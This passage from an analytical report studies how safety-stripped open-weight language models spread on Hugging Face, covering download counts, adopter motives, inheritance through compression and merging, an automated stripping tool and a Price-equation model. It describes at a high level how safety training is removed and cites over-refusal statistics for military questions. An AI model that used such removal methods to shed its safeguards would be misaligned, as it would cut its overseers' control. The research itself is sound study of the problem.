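One of the best-known stripped models is derived from a Qwen model with 27 billion weights that Alibaba released in 2026. By the middle of that year, the stripped version had about 216,000 downloads, over 40 times the average in Sokhansanj's study.

The developer whose records showed the falling totals also tracked two other models from the parent's family. On June 13, 2026, the one closer in size to the parent, with 35 billion weights, had 10.8 million downloads, and the other, which is much smaller, had 18.0 million. If the parent had about as many downloads as these two models, the stripped version had between 1.2% and 2% as many as its parent. If each download were one person's choice, at least 50 people would have chosen the original for each person who chose the stripped version.

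However, the 216,000 may be a monthly figure, since Hugging Face displays monthly downloads by default. In that case, the comparison should be with the siblings' monthly downloads, which come to between 2.7 and 4.5 million if their totals are spread evenly over four months. The stripped version would then have about 5% to 8% as many downloads as its parent. The estimate therefore changes by a factor of four depending on what the counter measured.

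The two download totals are also hard to compare because other accounts compress and republish both models, and downloads of those copies aren't counted in either. Other producers may have stripped the same parent, in which case this version's downloads are only part of the demand for stripped versions of it. The parent's total also includes downloads by people who wanted to fine-tune or compress it.

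Even an exact ratio would not give the selection coefficient of stripping. The parent has a large company's name behind it and was available first, so almost any outsider's derivative would be less popular. A derivative that is 2% as popular as its parent could still be more popular than every other derivative of the same model. The published figures do not show how popular those others were.

Download counts also leave out people who use models on a company's servers, as many do with ordinary models such as Llama and DeepSeek. Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter, a service that connects users to models on many companies' servers, and found one uncensored model among 529 in October 2025. Counting use on company servers would probably reduce the stripped models' share of the total.

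Other omissions make Hugging Face's download count understate use. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models in their census had spread to five other hosting platforms, whose downloads Hugging Face does not count. They also found 52 web applications running on such models. One had more than 14,000 active users, who are not counted because they never download the model.

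## What adopters choose, and why

Download and copy counts measure how far a stripped model has spread, but not why people chose it. An adopter, meaning a person or firm that picks a model to use or build on, may want one that doesn't refuse, but may also take a stripped model because it came with a program, topped a list or seemed popular. Stripping gives a model an advantage only when people choose it for its lack of refusals. If they choose it for its convenience or fame, the loss of safety training spreads as a passenger mutation does, because it comes with whatever attracted them.

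### What makers advertise

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* classifies the 11,598 models in its census by the uses their uploaders describe. Lin and colleagues grouped 61 tags that describe a use, such as role-play or coding, into ten categories and searched each model's page for those words. The search placed 97% of the models in at least one category, and a hand check of 100 models found the results 93% accurate.

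| Advertised use | Models | Share of census |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored use | 5,056 | 44% |
| Adult role-play | 3,446 | 30% |
| Sexual content | 2,411 | 21% |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 | 20% |
| Violent content | 832 | 7% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7% |
| Offensive security | 413 | 4% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3% |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 | 2% |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 | 2% |

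The shares add up to more than 100% because 2,915 models fall into several categories. The most common promise is that the model will answer anything, followed by role-play, which is often erotic. The census includes 1,390 models (12%) for coding, security or medicine, where legitimate questions can look harmful. Lin and colleagues label all ten categories "malicious functionalities", though the list includes anatomy and mental health.

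These figures describe what makers offer, which may differ from what users do. They also give extra weight to the models repackagers prefer to copy, because the census includes compressed copies. A role-play model with nine compressed copies is counted ten times in its row if the copies keep its description.

### What developers build

Applications are better evidence of demand, because somebody had to pick a model for each one. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications running on models from their census. Of these, 37 offer adult role-play, 15 uncensored chat, 10 hacking help or malicious code, and 8 adult storytelling, with some offering more than one. Excluding uncensored chat, which almost any stripped model can provide, the applications offer 55 services. For 47 of them (85.45%), the developer had chosen models whose advertised uses closely matched the service. Some companies made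 their own models for the purpose.

Part of that match could be due to chance. Nearly four-fifths of the applications use more than one model, and 30% of the models in the census advertise role-play. If one matching model was enough to count, a role-play service using three randomly chosen models would have had a match about two-thirds of the time, compared with about 10% for a hacking service. Lin and colleagues don't give a chance rate, and role-play dominates their sample, so the 85% is probably weaker evidence of deliberate choice than it seems.

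Some people also pay for access, which is further evidence of demand. One role-play application charges between $19.99 and $99.99 a month, and Lin and colleagues found 183 accounts whose owners said they had subscribed. Some of the demand is for material that is illegal almost everywhere. The application's operators had begun removing role-play prompts that involved child sexual abuse, and some users were looking for ways around the rules.

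10a Labs sorted its 1,643 GitHub projects by function and by intent. By function, 37% are general chatbots, 16% security tools and 16% tools for processing documents. By intent, 411 projects (25%) are explicitly malicious, which 10a Labs defines as designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. The other 1,232 are ambiguous, since people could use them for legitimate or harmful purposes.

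A project's function is a poor guide to intent. The collection has 257 security tools, nine malware generators and 92 projects for adult role-play or storytelling, 358 in all. Even if all of these were malicious, there would still be 53 malicious projects among the chatbots, document tools and other categories.

Lin and colleagues found far less malicious use on GitHub. Two reviewers spent seven days reading projects and identified 229 that used models from the census. Only 14, or 6%, offered a service the researchers considered malicious, and all 14 were for adult role-play or storytelling. Most of the rest were for running a chatbot on one's own computer. Lin and colleagues searched for the names of models, while 10a Labs also searched for words that describe applications, which could turn up more projects that advertise misuse. 10a Labs also used a language model instead of human reviewers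 to sort the projects.

We can't infer much about private use from either percentage, because fraudsters have little reason to publish code. Lin and colleagues also searched three underground forums and found that 32 of 16,106 listings concerned models from the census. Twenty advertised applications, and in the other 12 experienced users explained how to build one.

### Why people want fewer refusals

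Online discussions show adopters' reasons more directly. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run AI models on their own computers. Software grouped 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025 by topic, and one researcher then analysed 134 heavily discussed posts in detail.

Many members wanted control. One complained that a company had updated its model without notice and broken their work. Others wanted privacy, including one who used a model in therapy and had to keep patients' information off other people's servers. Cost also mattered, and one member calculated that processing eight billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost $20 in electricity at home and $400 through the cheapest online service.

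Of the motives that Lee and colleagues describe, only dislike of restrictions is a reason to choose a stripped model over an ordinary open-weight one. Members of the enthusiast forum they studied called the safety filters of commercial models "paternalistic", and one compared a restricted model to a knife too dull to cut. Members used stripped models to write anything from horror stories to erotic role-play, which some defended as safer than conventional pornography. Lee and colleagues don't count how many members held each view, and the forum may not represent people who use a stripped model inside somebody else's application.

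Refusals can also get in the way of legitimate work. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, had US Army veterans write 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that a model might consider unsafe. Across 31 public models, the refusal rate ranged from 26% for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, to 98.2% for a model from Amazon. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes military models and would benefit if ordinary models looked inadequate. They chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so the rates don't show how often a soldier would be refused in everyday use.

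When FitzGerald and colleagues stripped their own military model, the share of questions it answered rose from 3.0% to 69.5%. Without any stripping, DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7%, though it is too large for most home computers. Google's Gemma 3, which has 27 billion weights and can run on a powerful home computer, answered 48.4%. People who are tired of refusals can therefore switch to a more lenient ordinary model. A stripped model's advantage looks much smaller when it is compared with the most lenient ordinary model the adopter can run than when it is compared with its own parent.

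Some people who try to get round refusals don't need the answer. In a survey of chatbot users reported in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and looking for specific information were about equally common reasons for trying, each given by 13% to 14% of participants. These people were using ordinary chatbots, but similar curiosity probably accounts for some downloads of stripped models. Someone who downloads a model to see what it will say may not keep using it.

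How a model refuses also matters. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), flat refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial answers the least negative. The model's response style explained about 22% of the variation in participants' ethical judgements, while the user's intent explained less than 0.1%. Developers might therefore reduce demand for stripped models by having their models give the harmless part of an answer instead of a flat refusal, though the study didn't test this.

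### What removal costs

Removing refusals usually makes a model slightly worse at other things, because the changed weights also affect its other behaviour. After FitzGerald and colleagues stripped their military model, its scores on other military tasks fell by 2% on average, and the model still refused 29% of the veterans' questions. They concluded that military models need specialised training from an earlier stage to answer everything.

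Stripping a model can lower its scores on some tests more than others. The stripped Qwen model with about 216,000 downloads gets 83.8% of the answers right on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and its parent gets 84.4%. On TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that people commonly get wrong, the stripped model answers 282 correctly and its parent answers 329. This may be because a model altered to object less is also more likely to agree with popular mistakes.

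A stripped model is slightly worse than its parent for adopters whose requests the parent never refuses, but a 2% loss hardly matters to those whose requests it does refuse. As with Spiegelman's RNA, the advantage depends on the environment. The overall advantage of stripping therefore depends on how many adopters regularly meet refusals, which no study has measured.

People also have to notice a drawback before it can put them off. Lee and colleagues found that people who shared compressed models often published no standard test results, so users couldn't tell how the copies compared with the originals. Someone who downloads a compressed copy of a stripped model may notice mistakes without knowing whether they come from the stripping, the compression or the parent model.

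### Defaults and ease of access

Lee and colleagues list the "sharp learning curve" of running a model at home among the main things that put people off. One forum member asked why it should be any harder than running a web browser. This difficulty gives the easiest model to install an advantage over better ones.

Of the applications that 10a Labs found, 30% use the family of stripped models whose maker took a company's commission. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the family being available by default in a popular registry, and secondarily to the maker's large output of 1,566 repositories. The registry appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications, while direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in only 14%.

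The best-liked projects are built on less-used models. GitHub users can star a project to bookmark it or show approval. The 109 applications built on models by the producer with 1,800 copies average about 39 stars each (4,264 in total), compared with about five for the rest of the collection. The developers of prominent projects may have looked beyond the registry's defaults, although a few very popular applications could also explain the difference.

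Timing also suggests that access matters more than supply. Developers published about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, and the acceleration began in mid-2025. The number of newly stripped models jumped only in November 2025, from about 89 originals a month to about 338, after the release of a tool that automates the work. That was too late to have caused the acceleration in applications. 10a Labs argues that the growth in applications coincided with the registry maturing.

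That explanation is plausible, but 10a Labs didn't count applications built on ordinary models over the same months. AI coding assistants were making it easier to write and publish all kinds of software in 2025. If applications built on ordinary models multiplied as quickly, the registry made local models in general easier to use and gave stripped ones no particular advantage.

Defaults also make it harder to tell why developers choose a stripped model. 10a Labs considers the lack of safeguards in the ambiguous applications a deliberate design choice, which is surely true of a chatbot advertised as uncensored. But a developer might use a stripped model in a document tool because other models refuse to summarise crime reports, or because the example in a tutorial used it. The people who use the applications often make even less of a choice. The code in 110 of the projects connects to the messaging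 service Telegram, where people can talk to a stripped model without installing anything.

Hugging Face's own lists can also favour models that are already popular, because users can sort by downloads or "likes" (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Learning From the Best*, compared the most popular tenth of 66,909 models with the bottom 80%. When popularity was measured by downloads, the typical popular model had a description of 451 words, against 234 for an unpopular one, and more code examples. Wu and colleagues then trained a program to recognise popular models from features such as description length, number of files and model size. Given one popular and one unpopular model, it would rank the popular one higher about 86% of the time, although none of the features measures how good the model's answers are.

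Wu and colleagues caution that these associations may not be causal. For example, a company with a large staff may write better descriptions and also make better models. In their results, downloads and likes seem to measure different things. Compressed models were about as common among heavily downloaded models as among the rest, but they made up only 14.7% of models with many likes, compared with 31.1% of those with few. Wu and colleagues suggest that people treat a compressed copy as a way to run a model they already know. If so, likes would be a poor measure of demand for stripped models, since most of those on Hugging Face are compressed copies.

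### Copying other people's choices

People often choose something because others have chosen it. Salganik, Dodds and Watts measured this effect in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), using a website where 14,341 participants could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the 48 songs. The researchers divided the others among eight separate "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs, similar participants and download counts that started at zero, so large differences between the final rankings had to come from chance and from people following one another.

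The choices of participants who saw no download counts measured how appealing each song was by itself. In the eight worlds, the gap between hits and flops was wider than in this group, and it was harder to predict which songs would become hits. Both effects grew when the songs were listed in order of downloads, which made popularity more prominent. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

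*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, reversed the rankings so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered their popularity in the long run.

Choosing a stripped model is similar in some ways to choosing a song. Nobody can try thousands of models, and judging one takes far longer than listening to a song, so adopters have more reason to rely on popularity. But they can easily check whether a model still refuses, so stripped models that don't work should do badly, as the worst songs did, while early visibility and luck should largely decide which of the working ones become popular. The 52 web applications that Lin and colleagues studied fit this expectation. They used 98 stripped or raw models in all, but 18 applications used the same one, a 13-billion-weight model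 for role-play and storytelling. The next most common appeared in ten applications and the third in six. The leading model may simply be the best at role-play, or the operators of these sites may have looked at what their competitors were using.

Copying alone can make some things far more popular than others that are equally good. In the random copying model, each newcomer picks an earlier adopter at random and adopts the same thing, and occasionally someone introduces something new. Suppose 60 of 100 people use AI model A and 40 use AI model B. The next 100 will split 60 to 40 on average, but a shift of about five percentage points either way is normal, because the standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 0.049. The following round starts from the new split. After many rounds, a few variants are very common and most are rare or gone. Biologists call this process drift when it happens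 to genes.

Bentley and colleagues proposed in 2004 that much of culture changes in this way. *Dog Movie Stars and Dog Breed Popularity* reports that they found the same pattern in many areas of culture, with a few common variants and the vast majority very rare, and showed that random copying is enough to produce it. The areas they studied include dog breeds, pop charts, first names and keywords in scientific papers, according to the review *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*.

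Downloads on Hugging Face have the same shape, but that doesn't show that people copy each other at random, because other processes can generate identical distributions, as critics cited in the review point out. For example, downloads would also be concentrated if a few models were much better than the rest and everybody chose carefully.

The best-known test of whether quality matters comes from dog breeds. The American Kennel Club registered about 2,500 Irish setter puppies in 1961, more than 60,000 in 1974 and about 3,000 in 1986. Ghirlanda, Acerbi and colleagues asked whether people prefer breeds that make better pets in *Fashion vs. Function in Cultural Evolution* (2013). They combined registrations of over 50 million dogs between 1926 and 2005 with owners' reports on 14 traits, such as trainability and aggression, for 80 breeds. Of the 56 correlations between these traits and four measures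 of popularity, only two were statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about three, and neither of the two remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

Longer-lived breeds were no more popular than others. The breeds with the most inherited disorders were more popular, though they had become somewhat less so since 1996. Ghirlanda and colleagues concluded that fashion had mattered more than function. Their data cover temperament, health and lifespan but not appearance, so owners may have been choosing dogs for their looks. The behaviour reports were also recent, so the researchers had to assume that breeds had not changed much in 80 years, but they got the same result using only the last ten years of registrations.

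### Telling preference from fashion

The dog study suggests a way to test whether people choose stripped models for their quality. A researcher could take all the stripped versions of one parent, measure how often each refuses and how much capability it has lost, and see whether the better ones get more downloads and copies. Comparing versions of the same parent would remove the effect of the parent's fame. If quality made no difference among versions that all work, that would point to fashion, convenience or the producer's reputation as the reason for people's choices. Existing tests can't answer the question because, for example, Sokhansanj tested only one stripped model from each family.

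Hosting platforms are also a rough equivalent of the eight worlds in the music experiment. Many of the models in Lin and colleagues' census are on platforms other than Hugging Face, including 1,670 on ModelScope and 2,473 on OpenCSG. If adopters were choosing on quality, the same models should lead on every platform, whereas copying would produce different leaders. The comparison would be weaker than the experiment because the platforms aren't separate. Many of their users also visit Hugging Face, and people who mirror models may pick those already popular there.

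Under random copying, a variant that gained ground last year is no more likely than any other to gain ground this year. The popularity of dog breeds and first names, by contrast, can keep moving in one direction for years. According to *Dog Movie Stars and Dog Breed Popularity*, names and breeds that become popular quickly also tend to fall out of favour quickly. An older theory, which *The Logic of Fashion Cycles* describes, explains fashions by status, with people copying those they look up to, who then move on to something else to stand apart.

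Random copying changes a variant's share less when more people are choosing. With 100 independent adopters in each round, it typically moves an evenly matched variant's share by five percentage points, but with 10,000 it moves the share by only half a point. So if a model rises from obscurity to a large share of thousands of downloads within weeks, the cause is probably not random copying alone. Chance can matter more when few people decide, as with compressed copies, where three accounts made 52% of the total.

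But a quick rise and fall in a model's popularity doesn't prove fashion, because AI models do become outdated. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) compared the 1,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face at four dates between 2022 and April 2024. About half of the list changed from each date to the next, and 2,535 different models appeared on it. The equivalent list for NPM, a registry of ordinary software, contained only 1,127 different packages. Either fashion or rapid technical progress could explain this turnover. For stripped models, one could check when a version loses its users. Losing them when a better parent model comes out would suggest preference, while losing them earlier, when another stripped version of the same parent becomes popular, would suggest fashion.

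The same researchers found that a model's popularity is only weakly related to how many new models people build from it. On average, a model with ten times as many downloads had only about 1.4 times as many direct descendants. People who build new models seem to choose differently from people who only download them, so random copying could describe one group well and the other badly.

*Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) came closest to measuring a model's appeal over time, using a formula for how scientific papers gather citations. The formula predicts how many fine-tuned versions a model will have after a given number of months from three numbers: how soon interest peaks, how long it lasts and the model's "relative fitness", written λ. The total levels off at e^λ − 1, so a model with λ = 1 ends up with about two fine-tunes and one with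 λ = 5 with about 147. But the researchers calculated λ from the same growth curves it describes, so a high value shows that a model attracted many fine-tunes, but not whether it was better, better known or easier to find. The predictions can also be far off. From 20 days of data, the method predicted that DeepSeek R1 would have 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days, more than the entire Qwen family had by March 2026.

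No published study appears to have compared downloads of AI models, stripped or not, with what random copying would produce. Hugging Face's counting errors may offer an accidental version of the experiment with upside-down rankings. A model whose count was far too high would have appeared near the top when people sorted by popularity. If genuine downloads of such models rose after the error and fell once it was corrected, that would be direct evidence that download counts influence people's choices.

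## How lost safety training is inherited, and how often it is removed afresh

Adopters' preferences can change the population of models only if derivatives keep what adopters liked in the parent, a condition Lewontin called heredity. Stripped models meet it when somebody compresses, merges or fine-tunes one and the result still answers requests that ordinary models refuse. But people also strip ordinary models, which adds stripped models with no stripped parent. A rising share of stripped models could therefore mean that people prefer to build on them, or only that people keep stripping ordinary ones. A tumour, by contrast, grows almost entirely by inheritance, because the mutation that starts a clone is rare and the clone then grows by cell division.

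### What a derivative keeps

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin and colleagues compared derivatives with their parents. The 106 models they tested included 48 derivatives, 12 made by each of four methods, and the parents of those derivatives. They counted a model as complying with a harmful request if its reply contained none of 227 phrases that models commonly use to refuse.

| How people made the derivative | Parents' compliance | Derivatives' compliance | Change (points) |
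|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 71.90% | 68.11% | −3.79 |
| Merging | 62.46% | 65.82% | +3.36 |
| Further training | 20.61% | 77.58% | +56.97 |
| Direct editing of weights | 12.51% | 68.03% | +55.52 |

Compression and merging mostly pass on an earlier loss of safety training. The parents in those two rows already complied with most requests, and so did their derivatives. With only 12 derivatives per method, chance could easily produce gaps of three or four points. Further training and direct editing usually removed safety training afresh, turning models that refused most requests into models that answered most of them.

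A model that produced nonsense could avoid all 227 phrases and look compliant, so Lin and colleagues had other language models rate the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. The ratings followed the same pattern. Direct editing raised the average from 1.52 to 4.32, while compression left it nearly unchanged (4.47 for the parents and 4.39 for the derivatives).

The sample is biased, however, because Lin and colleagues drew the 48 derivatives from models they had already labelled "uncensored". If somebody merged a stripped model with an ordinary one and the result refused most requests, it would probably not have that label, so the sample would miss it. The table is good evidence that the trait can survive compression and merging, but it doesn't show how often a stripped model's derivatives lose it.

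Merging can dilute the trait. One merge in the sample had a parent that answered 47 of the 55 requests and another that answered 26. The merge answered 32, below the midpoint of 36.5. A dividing cell has no comparable way to pass on part of a mutation. Merging doesn't always dilute the trait, though. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work by Hammoud and colleagues, who found that combining a safety-trained model with an uncensored one often gives a model without safety training.

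Lin and colleagues identified how 98% of the models in their census were made: 8,647 by compression, 744 by merging, 1,620 by further training and 548 by direct editing. By this count, about four in five inherited their lack of safeguards. But compressed models rarely have derivatives of their own, so inheritance looks less important among the models people are likely to build on. In the 10a Labs census, 3,471 of the 4,018 uncompressed stripped models (86%) are originals, whose makers removed the safeguards afresh, and the other 547 are merges.

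Some apparently fresh removals are really inherited. Lin and colleagues describe one model made by further training an already uncensored model on harmful text. Such cases were probably uncommon among the 12 further-trained models tested, because the parents of those 12 complied with only 20.61% of requests on average, slightly less than the 23% for models labelled as safety-trained.

Safety training can also weaken without anyone intending it. The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that harmless-looking fine-tuning, like harmful fine-tuning, can weaken a model's safety behaviour, and that researchers are developing methods to preserve it. A hospital that trains a model on its discharge notes might therefore make it refuse less. Of the ways a model can lose its refusals, this is the most like a mutation in a cell, because nobody chose it. Such a model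 does not count as stripped under the definition used here, and a census that relies on makers' descriptions would not find it.

Models inherit other weaknesses too. Attackers can search for prompts that make a particular model misbehave. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that prompts developed against a base model work better on its fine-tunes than prompts developed against unrelated models. Weaknesses pass only from parent to fine-tune, because fine-tuning changes a copy of the parent's weights and not the parent itself.

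Behaviour can also pass between models that share no weights. Lin and colleagues identified 398 training datasets that contained harmful text. Language models had generated 55 of these, and the makers of 11 said they had used an uncensored model. A model trained on that text learns from a model that Hugging Face's records don't list as its parent.

### Changes that go in one direction

Laufer and colleagues studied inheritance on a much larger scale, though for other traits. They treated the metadata of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face (each model's licence, languages, task and tags) as a rough equivalent of DNA. They measured how similar two models' metadata were, giving more weight to unusual terms. Models in the same family tree were far more similar than random pairs.

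In a study by Laufer and colleagues, two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random changes would give the opposite result. If a parent has 100 traits and each child changes one at random, each child differs from the parent in one trait, and the two children usually differ from each other in two. If both children make the same change, they still differ from the parent in one trait but are identical to each other. Laufer and colleagues conclude that models change quickly and that the changes are directed.

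Licences, the legal terms on which people may use a model, are a clear example. In 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, the child had a different licence from its parent. Laufer and colleagues arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted these changes, and 84% of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. Licences that companies such as Meta and Google wrote for their own models tend to come earlier in this order than more open standard licences.

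Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids uses such as sexual chatbots and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. When makers of derivatives change the licence, they most often choose Apache 2.0 or MIT, standard licences with no such conditions. Laufer and colleagues note that this may break the parent model's terms, and suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs fear of legal enforcement. Lin and colleagues found a similar disregard for licences among the 52 web applications they studied, 25 of which made commercial use of models whose licences restrict it.

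Relaxing a licence and stripping a model both remove a limit that the original developer set. But Laufer and colleagues measured only metadata, such as licences, so their results don't show whether refusals, which are part of the weights, are inherited. They also left merges out of the similarity analysis, because a merged model has several parents and doesn't fit into a simple tree.

Some of the resemblance between siblings may come from software that fills in the same fields for every model. About 30% of derivatives have descriptions that include "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues also note that changes to Hugging Face's website affect what people report about their models.

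A parent model's description is also, on average, about twice as long as its child's. The censuses of stripped models depend on these descriptions, so this shortening matters for them. Some models on Hugging Face are nearly 40 generations from their original base, and the later ones probably have less on their pages to identify them.

Laufer and colleagues define the mutation rate of a trait, such as the licence, as the share of parent-child pairs in which the two models differ on it. Researchers could measure how refusals are inherited in the same way, by testing a sample of pairs on harmful requests and counting changes from refusing to complying separately from changes in the other direction.

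### The jump in fresh removal

According to 10a Labs, stripping a model before November 2025 required a working knowledge of how language models operate internally. After the automated tool appeared, the number of originals made each month rose from about 89 to about 338. Around 44% of the originals in the census were made in the last four and a half months it covers.

The tool probably caused much of this increase. None of the originals from October 2025 came from it, but 132 of those from November did, or 55.5% of that month's total. The remaining 106 or so are slightly more than the earlier monthly average, so the tool's models seem to have added to the usual production.

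The tool's share was still 54% in early 2026. If that share held over the whole period, people were stripping about 155 models a month by other methods, well above the earlier average of 89. Either something else was also increasing production, or some makers used the tool without mentioning it. Unreported use is plausible, because 10a Labs found no indication of the method for 21% of originals.

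The tool also brought in more people, and the number of producers rose from about 640 to at least 1,055. Those who used the tool were more likely to publish again. Of them, 48.7% published only one stripped model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning.

A larger number of removals may not mean a higher rate. Biologists measure mutation rates per cell division, and the nearest equivalent here is the share of ordinary models' derivatives that somebody has stripped of safety training. If people made four times as many derivatives of every kind, the number of removals would quadruple while that share stayed the same.

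The growth of Hugging Face allows a very rough estimate of the rate. Laufer and colleagues counted 1.86 million models in 2025, and *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing models' ancestry, gives 2.9 million for July 2026. If the two counts are a year apart, Hugging Face gained about 87,000 models a month, and 338 is about 0.4% of that. The rate among language models with safety training must be higher, because the 87,000 include image and speech models that have no refusals to remove.

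### A lineage of models or a practice

The account that used the tool to strip 72 model families in 79 days created 72 separate origins of lost safety training. The cells of a tumour usually descend from one altered cell, but stripped models from different families do not descend from a common stripped model. The account carried the method from one family to the next by using the same tool.

The origins of stripped models as a whole also show that people often remove safety training afresh. 10a Labs found that 1% of new stripped models were based on models from Chinese developers in early 2024, rising to 55% by the second quarter of 2025. The share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Most of these base models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Copying a stripped version of Meta's Llama cannot produce a stripped version of Qwen, because the two have different weights, so people had to strip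 the Qwen models afresh. 10a Labs thinks they did so because Qwen was widely available, rather than because they particularly wanted Chinese models.

Over a few months, stripped models persist much as a cancer clone does, through copies of a particular altered model. Over several years, newer base models replace older ones and whole model families fall out of use, but the practice of stripping persists as people learn it from one another and apply it to each new release.

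People pass on the practice of removing safety training partly by sharing files. Lin and colleagues found that the makers of 180 directly edited models named the script they had used, and they named only six scripts in total. Makers of 637 models listed their training data, and the most popular dataset was used in 87 models. These scripts and datasets also have descendants, though not in the sense that Hugging Face records.

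Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, argues that people seldom pass on culture by exact copying. One person sees what another has made and works out how to make something similar, so the second version differs from the first. This reasonably describes how people learn from forum instructions to strip a model of its safety training. Software passes the method on more exactly, because everyone who downloads a program gets the same one and needn't understand how it works.

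Frank (2012) draws on the biologist George Williams, who defined an evolutionary unit as hereditary information on which selection acts more strongly than imperfect copying degrades it. This definition helps to compare the practice of removing safety training with the models that result. A model's weights could qualify, since copying a file is exact and compression hardly changes whether the model refuses. An automated tool for removing safety training could also qualify. Fine-tuning was a weaker candidate because most people tried it once and then abandoned it.

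Nettle discusses a similar choice for songs. We can treat people as the individuals that inherit songs, or treat each performance as an individual whose ancestors are earlier performances and whose environment is people. The second approach suits AI models better, because a model usually has definite parents. But Nettle warns that ancestry loses its meaning when something has too many parents, and one merge in Lin and colleagues' census combined six models, two of them uncensored.

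Treating models as the individuals leaves the difficulty that people change the offspring as well as choosing which models have them. Some remove the safety training from derivatives of ordinary models. A measure of selection that ignored this would wrongly attribute the resulting growth in stripped models to those models' own reproduction.

### The Price equation

The Price equation separates the two sources of growth. George Price's *Selection and Covariance* (1970) introduced it in a general mathematical treatment of selection, and biologists have since applied it well beyond genetics. For a population of models, it can be written as follows.

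*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Each symbol has a simple meaning when the trait is being stripped.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *z* | 1 for a stripped model and 0 for an ordinary one |
| *z̄* | The average of *z*, which is the stripped share of the population |
| Δ*z̄* | The change in that share from one generation to the next |
| *w* | The number of derivatives a model leaves |
| *w̄* | The average number of derivatives per model |
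| Δ*z* | The average *z* of a model's derivatives minus the model's own *z* |

Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance between how many derivatives a model leaves and whether it is stripped. It is positive if stripped models leave more derivatives on average than ordinary ones, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if they leave the same number. E(*w* Δ*z*) is the average over all parents of the number of derivatives multiplied by how much those derivatives differ from their parent. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls these the selection term and the transmission term. Their sum divided by *w̄* is the change in the stripped share.

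Let *q* be a parent's share of the old population and *q′* the share of the new population that descends from it. The old average is the sum of *q* × *z* over all parents, and the new average is the sum of *q′* × (*z* + Δ*z*). Subtracting the old average from the new one gives the two sums in the equation.

Δ*z̄* = Σ(*q′* − *q*)*z* + Σ*q′* Δ*z*

The first sum is the effect of some parents having a larger share of the descendants than of the old population. The second is the effect of descendants differing from their parents. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* presents the Price equation in this form, which is equal to the covariance version but easier to calculate by hand.

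Because the equation only rearranges definitions, it is true of any population and predicts nothing. Critics have compared it to a footballer who says the team will win by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner replies that a beginner needs to know this, and that the equation likewise defines what selection is. Once a change has been measured, the equation shows how much of it came from selection.

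### An invented example

Suppose there are 10,000 models, of which 200 (2%) have been stripped of their safety training and 9,800 are ordinary. People make three derivatives of each stripped model, all of them also stripped. They make two derivatives of each ordinary model and strip 1% of those.

The stripped models have 600 derivatives, all of them stripped. The ordinary models have 19,600, of which 196 are stripped. The new generation therefore has 20,200 models, of which 796, or 3.94%, are stripped. The share has risen by 1.94 percentage points.

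Selection accounts for half of the rise. Stripped models made up 2% of the parents, but 600 of the 20,200 derivatives, or 2.97%, descend from them, an increase of 0.97 points. This increase is due to adopters' preference if we assume that preference is why stripped models leave more derivatives. The covariance would be the same if they left more because they were easier to find.

Fresh removal accounts for the other half. Descendants of ordinary models make up the remaining 97.03% of the new generation, and people removed safety training from 1% of them, which adds another 0.97 points. The covariance version gives the same answer, since Cov(*w*, *z*) and E(*w* Δ*z*) are both 0.0196, and dividing each by the average of 2.02 derivatives per model gives 0.0097.

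If fresh removal were as rare as mutation in a cell, one in a million of the ordinary models' derivatives would be stripped, which is roughly the chance that a dividing cell disables any particular gene. The selection term would still be 0.97 points, but the transmission term would fall to about 0.0001 points, and the share would rise to 2.97%. In a population of this size, fresh removal would not be expected to produce even one stripped model.

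Geneticists can usually ignore the transmission term because, as Nettle explains, cells copy DNA faithfully and mutations are random with respect to what the gene does, so the average difference between parents and offspring is close to zero. A lasting trend in one direction therefore implies selection. The same inference fails for safety-stripped models because the people who strip them choose the direction of the change and make it often.

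Changing the number of derivatives shows how misleading the trend alone can be.

| Derivatives per stripped model | Derivatives per ordinary model | Share of ordinary models' derivatives that people strip | Effect of selection (points) | Effect of fresh removal (points) | New stripped share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1% | +0.97 | +0.97 | 3.94% |
| 3 | 2 | One in a million | +0.97 | +0.0001 | 2.97% |
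| 2 | 2 | 1% | 0 | +0.98 | 2.98% |
| 1 | 2 | 1% | −0.99 | +0.99 | 2.00% |

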